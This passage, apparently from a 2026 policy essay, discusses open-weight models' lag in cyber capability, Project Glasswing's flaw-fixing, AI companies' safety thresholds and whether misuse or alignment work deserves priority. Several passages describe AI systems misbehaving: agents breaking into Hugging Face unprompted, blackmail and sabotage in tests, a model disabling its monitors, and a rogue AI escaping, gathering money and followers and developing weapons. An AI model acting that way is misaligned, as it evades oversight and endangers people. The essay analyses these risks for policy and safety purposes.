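| Type | Cyber attack on infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Better detection of intruders, agreements to prosecute them abroad | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | AI tools that protect networks, shared warnings | Vaccines that work against many related viruses |
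| Remedy | Spare equipment, rapid repair plans, compensation | Disease surveillance, stockpiled protective equipment, rapid vaccine production |

Some measures fit more than one row. Protective equipment, for example, can prevent the first infections as well as slow an outbreak. The scheme is still a good way to check whether a government's plan devotes all its spending to preventing attacks and none to recovering from them.

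### How long is the buffer?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of the buffer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short security tasks, it did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it had fewer of these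 simulations.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise the four-month figure to nearly eight months. The essay also acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap, because some may run open models through services that degrade their performance.

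Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, an equally capable one would appear between August and November 2026. At the time, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told people to prepare for these abilities to be broadly available in 6, 12 or 24 months, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*.

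### What open models could do by November

None of the published tests shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview by then. In August, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of turning browser flaws into attacks. It helped with everything the testers asked, and no safeguard blocked them.

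Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the same month. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber. Counted from its release, that lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview's jump. AISI had rightly warned that its own figure could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

But one dangerous ability had already spread. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model started from fixes that Firefox's developers had published in their code but not yet sent to users, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Mythos Preview had raised concern partly because it could write attacks from published fixes, so the buffer for that task lasted at most about six months, although the two models took different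 tests.

GLM-5.3 also makes Toner's worry about existing models more concrete. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same underlying model. Other groups with enough money and skill could do similar work on weights that are already public, so a buffer can end without anyone training a new model from scratch.

### Did Project Glasswing use the time?

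Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to defenders through Project Glasswing. This was Toner's strategy in practice, since the temporary restriction gave software makers time to fix flaws. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks among the first partners. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. In June, it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

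Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Finding them was easier than fixing them, so progress now depended on how fast people could confirm, report and repair them.

Some partners repaired many flaws. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. Open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, repaired much less. The table gives three counts from Anthropic's data.

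| Date (2026) | What it counts | Total | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Serious open-source flaws reported to projects | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| 2 November | Flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, without duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 | 217 (4%) |
| 30 November | Flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

The May count comes from Techzine, the next from the security company VulnCheck via Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), and the last from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two November totals are so close that they may cover nearly the same flaws. If so, Anthropic probably confirmed many repairs that were not yet in its ledger. The ledger must also omit some partners' repairs, because Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the ledger marks as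 fixed.

Even the higher figure is low. If projects repaired 629 flaws at a steady pace from April to the end of November and continued at that pace, they would need about another four and a half years to repair the other 4,458. This projection is pessimistic because many of the reports were recent, but it is far longer than any estimate of the buffer.

The buffer may have been long enough. The 5,087 flaws average about seven or eight per project. Techzine puts the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks, so a project that fixed them one at a time could finish in about 15 weeks, within even a four-month buffer. But the flaws were probably concentrated in some projects, and the reports did not all arrive in April.

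Human review caused much of the delay. By 8 October Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything, leaving the checking to the projects' own staff. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Some other maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

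VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings in total, but only 15 new repairs in the ledger since September. It also reports that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that received public identification numbers through Anthropic's work. This could mean most of the flaws matter little, or that defenders found them before attackers did. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to check its claims.

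So companies with large security teams used the time well, while much of the open-source software they rely on went unfixed. Maintainers needed people to check reports and write fixes, so more free access to the model would not have solved this. Anthropic could have hired more reviewers before generating so many findings.

### A repair has to reach the user

Publishing a security patch can briefly increase the danger, because an attacker can study what changed and work out the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of how quickly its models could do this. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Its first demonstration that a flaw was exploitable took 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight attacks took about 5.7 hours.

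Organisations take much longer than that to install an update, because they often have to test it and then shut systems down. Axios notes that most attacks already use known but unpatched flaws. With a model like GLM-5.3, attackers can exploit this delay without access to Mythos Preview. The useful response is to shorten the delay, for instance by installing urgent updates automatically and keeping backups in case one causes a failure.

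Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. Under such a policy, a project normally has 30 days to fix a flaw before the details become public. This would encourage faster repairs, but a volunteer who needs two weeks per flaw could fix only about two in that time.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic of open release counters in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. This is probably true of hospitals, so they need outside help with security as well as better tools.

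### Preparing for a biological attack

These figures can't simply be applied to biology, and AISI warns against extending its results to other kinds of ability. Toner thought the buffer period for biology had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had said its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

That buffer may now be over for some kinds of advice. OpenAI's o3, which outdid most specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols, scores about 147 on Epoch AI's general index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores about 152. The margins of error overlap, and a general index is weak evidence of skill in virology. Still, a ban on releasing the weights of models with expert-level virology skills might come too late to keep advice of o3's quality from spreading.

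Society therefore has to prepare on the assumption that some attackers will have capable models. In August 2026, RAND published its strategy of nine measures, some of which will take years. In January it had held a workshop with Helena, an organisation that works on global problems. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the workshop's 22 participants worked on several points in the path to harm, from AI models to supply chains, and identified what each proposal depended on and how it might fail.

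The main preparations beyond screening take very different amounts of time. Protective equipment is probably the quickest, because factories already make masks and respirators. A government mainly has to buy, store and eventually replace them, and it could begin within months. Surveillance takes longer to expand, and a national system would probably take years, because health agencies need laboratories, trained staff and agreements to share results.

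Vaccines for an unknown pathogen cannot be ready in advance. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and it built on years of earlier research. Governments can prepare factories and trials so that the next vaccine comes sooner. A vaccine that worked against many strains would help even more, but researchers have spent decades trying to make one for influenza.

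These measures depend on one another. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every week, though real outbreaks don't grow this regularly. If nothing slowed it, it would reach the whole world in about 26 weeks, long before a vaccine that took 48 weeks was ready. If protective equipment and other precautions stretched the doubling time to four weeks, there would be about 410,000 infections (100 × 2¹²) when the vaccine arrived. Surveillance that detected the weekly-doubling outbreak four weeks sooner would let people respond when there were a sixteenth as many cases.

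### Why cyber and biology need different mixes

Restricting a model with dangerous cyber capabilities makes most sense as a short head start for defenders. The same capabilities help both attackers and defenders find flaws, so a long restriction would also keep the model from many of the people who need it. Most software can be repaired within weeks once a flaw is confirmed, and organisations can recover from many attacks. Most of the money should therefore go to repairing software, installing updates and restoring systems. A developer that withholds a model should pay for enough reviewers and maintainers to confirm and repair flaws during the delay.

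The case for long restrictions is strongest in biology, because few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, an outbreak can spread far beyond its first victims, and the best countermeasures take years. Controls on models alone are unlikely to last that long if open models keep trailing closed ones by only months. Controls on DNA and other materials can last longer, because an attacker who downloads a model still has to obtain the materials. Governments should start slow preparations such as surveillance networks and vaccines now, because delaying a model's release by a few months would not give them enough time to finish.

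Old industrial systems are an exception to the advice about cyber. If a water company can't replace its control software for ten years, neither a six-month head start nor a list of flaws will protect it. It needs to keep the equipment off the internet, limit what any one command can do, and train its staff to run the plant by hand.

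## In what order do AI companies' own rules require protections?

Leading AI companies have written rules about which protections a model needs and when. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have declared that models had reached danger levels only in biology, chemistry or hacking. Neither had announced that a model had reached its thresholds for automating AI research.

### If-then commitments

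Most of these rules are built from if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes these as commitments to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Its main example is a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance (for instance, above 10%) of making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophe, the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

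People can accept this kind of commitment without forecasting general AI. Those who expect dangerous models next year can agree to it alongside those who never expect them, because the second group expects to pay for little more than the tests. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, also argues that such commitments help companies plan. Anthropic said that teams including security and red-teaming had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

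Safeguards that take a long time to prepare still require a forecast, although Karnofsky would gain some time by having companies act when tests suggest that a capability is near. These tests are much better at ruling out a danger than confirming it, because developers can't ask novices to build a real weapon and mostly use easier tests, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may still be of little help in a laboratory.

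### What companies have declared so far

| Date | Company and level | Finding | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Could not rule out the need | Classifiers, stronger weight security |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, High in biology | Precaution | Misuse safeguards, weight security |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, High in cyber | Precaution | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
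| April 2026 | Anthropic, CB-1 | Probably reached | ASL-3 protections, already in force |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, CB-2 | Not reached, but less clearly than before | None newly required |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Reached | Safeguards during development as well as release |

Anthropic's early rules grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. It first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it. The new deployment measures covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They included classifiers, slower checks after the conversation, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and rapid retraining when someone found one. They were meant to stop long chains of expert help, so Anthropic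 did not try to block single, widely available facts such as the formula for sarin.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave. In the same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that a catastrophe would require many people to have an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That judgement about likelihood is reasonable, but a single thief could also give many people access by publishing the weights.

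OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. It promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

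OpenAI faced a test of that promise on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level in cyber for GPT-6 Astra. It paused the internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then, in expert-led tests, Astra had combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. This direct evidence is firmer than the biological findings, partly because a tester can safely attack a real browser but can't safely make a real weapon.

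It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It had left the Critical safeguards unspecified in 2025, so it had to write them when the model already existed. A company in that position can end its halt by writing a standard, without needing an outsider to agree that the standard is good enough.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. It also reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. But the Hugging Face break-in was also a reason for these steps, so they weren't due to the threshold alone.

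### The moving line for new biological weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. When Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February, a model would have reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and if the new weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19.

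Anthropic changed this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published its findings on Mythos 5. Under the new wording, which also appears in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the model has to replace the scarce human expertise a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. The weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold but could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

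That description of Mythos 5 sounds closer to the February wording than to the May wording. The model might still not have crossed the old line, which required a worse weapon. Anthropic may also be right that the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. But a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the company can redefine it shortly before applying it.

The finding had a limited effect on Anthropic's plans. If Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, the company's plan would have been to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4.

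### Thresholds for AI research and autonomy

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI requires only better security. The Critical level is either a superhuman research agent or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that point, too, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

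Anthropic has found its own version hard to define. Its earlier AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is close to what crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer included the threshold.

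By July, the threshold would be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective computing behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81 (9²). Anthropic also said that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. AI systems could therefore do a large part of the research before the company had to declare that the threshold had been met.

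OpenAI has no comparable trigger for autonomy. It studies long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as "Research Categories", but sets no High or Critical level for them. Instead, it requires some protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cyber, because a model that can hack might also disable the systems that monitor and contain it.

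AI companies' rules have required misuse safeguards first, then some alignment safeguards once a model can hack. This order partly reflects which dangers appeared first and which ones companies know how to test for. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure, so a danger that is hard to measure could arrive without triggering any safeguards.

### When a company can't rule a danger out

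Acting on uncertain evidence makes sense when the safeguard costs little, and Anthropic found that it could put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. Uncertain evidence is much less useful for persuading others. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to urge governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most of the quick biology tests but nobody could show that the danger was high. By the time laboratory trials finish, more powerful models are already available.

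This also weakens the original appeal of if-then commitments, which was that people who disagreed about the future could agree on what a test had found. In biology, they still disagree after seeing the results.

### Safeguards without measurable targets

Even when a company's rules set a clear threshold, they may not make clear which safeguard it requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' rules against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

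Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each measure of danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work. A company might promise, for instance, that if novices using a model pass a certain laboratory test, its safeguards must withstand 500 hours of expert attack without a universal jailbreak being found. An outsider could check that promise, but the published rules more often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss pausing. The forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance.

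The scores measure only what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than that. They also predate Anthropic's February rewrite, which replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a call for "strong arguments" that a model is safe. The new approach is more flexible, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes such an argument good.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

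Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Both promises cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. No level of biological ability triggers them by itself, and the policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, probably its most consequential restriction of 2026, therefore did not depend on a cyber threshold.

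Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that its evidence of danger was ambiguous, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest protections, such as SL5, might be impossible without outside help.

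These reasons are strongest for protections like SL5. They are weaker for protections that Anthropic can build by itself, as it did with ASL-3, and it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. In April it also clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

To address the problem of careless competitors, Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a developer that did not share them was close to building a more capable model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reserves a similar right to adjust its requirements, provided that overall risk does not rise. Anthropic's change goes further because its new promise does not apply when nobody knows how close a competitor is, whereas a promise with Karnofsky's clause still would.

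### Laws that build on company rules

Some laws now require developers to have such frameworks. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks, and companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's voluntary rules may go beyond what the law requires. These laws make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its published rules, but the risk of fines also gives companies a reason to keep those rules vague.

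## Should misuse safeguards come before alignment research?

AI companies' rules have put misuse safeguards first, partly because companies know how to test for those dangers. Whether researchers and funders should do the same is a separate question, since a person who works on one problem has less time for the other. Most arguments compare misuse with takeover, the extreme kind of misalignment in which AI systems seize control from people and keep it.

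### The ordering argument

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, estimated that if AGI were developed by 2070, there would be a 15% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future. Through its Worldview Prize, the fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35%. One response was *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author yieldthought.

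Yieldthought argued that AI improves gradually and that each new ability reaches the public soon after a laboratory first has it. The image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, and both were among the first things people made with its freely available successor, Stable Diffusion. Yieldthought expected a system just short of true AGI to come first, and expected somebody to deliberately use it for harm. Misalignment would come later, in this view, because it mainly becomes a problem when people can no longer check an AI system's work.

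On this view, humanity will face the danger from misalignment only if it first survives misuse. Yieldthought considered surviving misuse the bigger uncertainty, and therefore the better investment. In a reply to a commenter, yieldthought put the overall risk from misalignment "well below 5%".

*overall risk = chance of reaching the danger × 15%*

The overall risk falls below 5% only if the chance of reaching the danger is under one third. Yieldthought's estimate allowed for the possibility that misuse would end civilisation, that solving misuse would make alignment easier, or that misuse would prove so hard to control that governments slowed or stopped AI research. It did not claim a two-thirds chance for the first possibility alone.

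Misuse ending civilisation first, or governments halting AI, would have to be very likely to lower the risk from misalignment that much. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, and governments have a 20% chance of halting AI if it doesn't. The chance of AI development continuing is then 72% (0.9 × 0.8), which lowers a 15% risk from misalignment to 10.8%. Work on misuse would still have to cut that remaining risk by more than half to bring it below 5%. Yieldthought gave no separate probabilities for these events, so there is little reason to accept an estimate that low.

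Yieldthought was right that the 15% is conditional, but the Future Fund had already stated that it assumes AGI exists. The possibility that misuse destroys civilisation before anyone builds AGI would lower the fund's separate 60% forecast for AGI arriving by 2100, but not the 15%.

### Why coming first is not enough

One commenter objected that only misuse that ends civilisation can prevent a later takeover. A cyber attack that closed hospitals for a month would be terrible, but AI companies would survive it and keep building more capable systems.

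Yieldthought replied with the example of a person who tells every new model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. That person would presumably get a dangerous result sooner than someone who gave innocent instructions. The commenter answered that a model able to do this would be very close to causing a catastrophe without being asked, so preventing that kind of misuse would delay catastrophe only slightly. This seems right, although the argument doesn't rule out someone making a civilisation-ending pathogen with a much less capable system. Another commenter thought that people could fight catastrophic wars with superintelligent AI well before the AI started any itself.

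Even if misuse could end civilisation, knowing which danger comes first would not show which deserves more effort. Let *m* be the chance that misuse ends civilisation, and *a* the chance that misalignment does so if misuse has not.

*chance of surviving both = (1 − m) × (1 − a)*

The chance of surviving both dangers is the same whichever comes first. If the risk from misuse is 10% and the risk from misalignment is 15%, that chance is 76.5%. Cutting the misuse risk by one percentage point raises it by 0.85 points, and cutting the misalignment risk by one point raises it by 0.90. Priority therefore depends on how much the same effort would reduce each risk, which the ordering argument leaves out.

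Some safeguards against misuse are needed sooner because people can already use AI to cause serious harm, though not to end civilisation. That is a reason to have those safeguards ready in time, but it doesn't show that misuse deserves most of the money. A large disaster could also damage the institutions that would have to control later systems, or it could prompt governments to act, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

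Yieldthought's prediction that abilities would spread quickly has held up well, since the open-weight model could write attacks on Firefox. The prediction that misalignment would come later looks weaker, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with no attacker directing them. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated its priorities to reflect both more capable agents and growing misuse.

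### Which danger is more severe?

The case for concentrating on takeover appears in the comments on Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). O'Gara wanted more research on making models resist jailbreaks. Ryan Greenblatt first outlined his plan for managing misuse in one comment, and in another he explained why he doubted that misuse was the best problem for most people to work on. Redwood Research's version of the plan repeats this view. His doubt applied only to misuse through a company's own service, and he thought that preventing the theft of model weights was very useful.

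Greenblatt argued that cyber attacks or mass persuasion would need a huge number of requests to do enormous damage. Society would probably notice before the harm reached the equivalent of 10 million deaths, and heavy restrictions on powerful models would then be politically feasible.

He doubted that AI advice would much increase the chance of a biological attack that killed more than 100 million people. An attacker would still have to do laboratory experiments, and few competent people may want to kill on that scale. He acknowledged that many people who knew more than he did were more worried, partly because of information they considered too dangerous to publish.

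Another participant replied that if catastrophes are hard to cause, they should be hard for a rogue AI too. Greenblatt partly agreed, but argued that a rogue AI could keep the project going itself. It might earn money, build a cult, have the members set up a laboratory, and use tens of thousands of queries over six months to develop a weapon. A human attacker, by contrast, has to keep the project going and ask the right questions without alerting the company's monitors.

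A rogue AI would also be harder to stop once people noticed it. A company can close an attacker's account, but an escaped system might be running in data centres that nobody can find. It could gain power without a sudden attack, for instance by allying with a rogue state or running its own AI laboratory.

This is a good reason to think that takeover would be worse than most misuse. But it assumes that a system escapes, seeks power and keeps seeking it. Blackmail and sabotage by AI models in tests are already worrying, but *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, explains that nobody has shown that models can develop a lasting goal of undermining human control. Models may undermine control only as a means to some immediate objective.

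Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is dangerous mainly because of the power it would give to whoever used it, and only secondarily because it might go rogue. It could discover "recipes for ruin", cheap ways to make catastrophic weapons. He argues that useful discoveries are hard to separate from dangerous ones, citing quantum mechanics, which led to modern materials and medicine but also to nuclear weapons. If Nielsen is right, some of the worst misuse would come late, with systems as advanced as those that people fear might take over. His argument is a reason to prepare for severe misuse in the long run, but it doesn't show that misuse of today's models is nearly as severe as a takeover.

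GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* roughly estimates the risk from nearer-term systems. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add an expected 12,000 deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085), an enormous disaster but far from extinction. The estimate relies on expert judgement and a few historical cases, so the true risk could be much higher or lower.

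### Which problem can money reduce?

Greenblatt also thought that misuse was the easier problem, because a company could manage it with measures like those in his plan, and he saw this as a reason against working on it. He noted that serious misuse would threaten AI companies' commercial success, which gives them a reason to pay for safeguards themselves. An outside funder might therefore add more by paying for work that companies have less reason to do.

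In his reply, O'Gara did not claim that resistance to jailbreaks was the best thing to work on, and he did not think it should take up more than 5% or 10% of current research by people focused on AI safety. But he expected the field to grow to 10,000 people later in the decade, and he thought its most popular subjects at the time, studying models' internal workings and finding ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, could not absorb so many newcomers. Greenblatt agreed with nearly all of this. They disagreed about which problem an additional researcher should work on, but neither wanted the field to abandon either one.

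Another commenter thought the best reason to study misuse was political, because governments would regulate only after someone had shown that models were dangerous. Greenblatt replied that this argument supported testing for dangerous capabilities but gave little reason to work on countermeasures.

Events have since tested some of Greenblatt's premises:

- **Safeguards are feasible.** This has held up fairly well for biology, where classifiers have become cheaper and jailbreaks harder to find. Open-weight models remain a problem, but Greenblatt left them out of his argument.
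- **Large cyber attacks need many requests.** This is weaker now that one instruction can start hours of work by an agent.
- **Society would notice and respond.** Anthropic noticed serious cyber campaigns, though only on its own service. No AI-assisted attack has come close to the damage Greenblatt had in mind, so nobody knows how governments would respond to one.
- **Biology has other obstacles.** The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this for novices, but not for trained scientists.
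- **A rogue AI would persist by itself.** The Hugging Face break-in supports this only in part, because it did not show that agents would pursue power for months.

Judgements about AI's biological risks have changed quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 review in which researchers from several universities and companies essentially concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching its High level, and in May Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance in its weapons-planning trials by a factor of 2.53. Those trials tested only written plans, so the review may still have been right about real attacks. But a funder who relied on it would have had only a few months to reconsider.

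It is harder to tell whether money can reduce the risk from misalignment. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* claims that developers are already succeeding at intent alignment, or getting systems to try to do what people want. It observes that models have remained "really nice and somewhat naive" as training has increased. If this continues, more alignment research would achieve little. But good behaviour in conversation is only weak evidence of how agents will behave when they work unsupervised for hours, and the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against the claim.

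*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about alignment and urges people to consider other uses for the resources spent on it. If alignment is impossible, more research on it would achieve little, although the case against building general agents would be much stronger. Alignment research is therefore most valuable if the problem is hard but solvable.

Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, thinks developers would need to engage more deeply with philosophy and adopt safety standards like those in aerospace or cryptography. Without these changes, he expects any success to be largely luck. If he is right, what researchers work on may matter more than how many there are.

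Companies also have to adopt a technical solution for it to help. Commenters on yieldthought's post debated whether they would rather have governments fully committed to cooperating on AGI or a finished method for aligning it. One preferred cooperation, because companies might ignore a method that reduced their profits. Another preferred the method, because cooperating governments might still fail to find one. Companies might also ignore misuse safeguards such as DNA screening.

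Some critics of alignment research do not want it to stop. *Position* (2026) warns that governments or companies could use alignment methods for censorship, but opposes halting the research because misaligned systems could do more harm as they act with less supervision.

### Can researchers catch up later?

Putting misuse first by delaying alignment research until general agents are closer is safe only if researchers can then finish in time. Some of the work can be divided among many people, but some has to happen in sequence because the design of each experiment depends on the results of the last.

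Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs 10 years to solve alignment. Six of those years are work that must be done in sequence, and extra staff can speed up only the other four.

*total time = 6 years + (4 years ÷ increase in staff)*

With four times as many people, the work takes 7 years, which is a year less than the time available if general agents will arrive in 8 years. But if everyone waits three years and then hires a hundred times as many people, the work still takes slightly more than 6 years and finishes about a year late, and no amount of money at that point would make up for the delay.

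This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of alignment research is sequential, and nobody knows what would count as finishing it. Early research could also prove irrelevant if later systems work differently. AI systems might speed up the research, including the sequential part, but that would mean relying on systems whose alignment is uncertain, and people might be unable to judge whether a far more intelligent system's answer was right.

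The argument also applies to slower misuse safeguards, such as secure chips and new vaccines. It therefore supports starting slow work early on both misuse and alignment, rather than spending everything on work that produces results this year.

### How the speed of progress changes the choice

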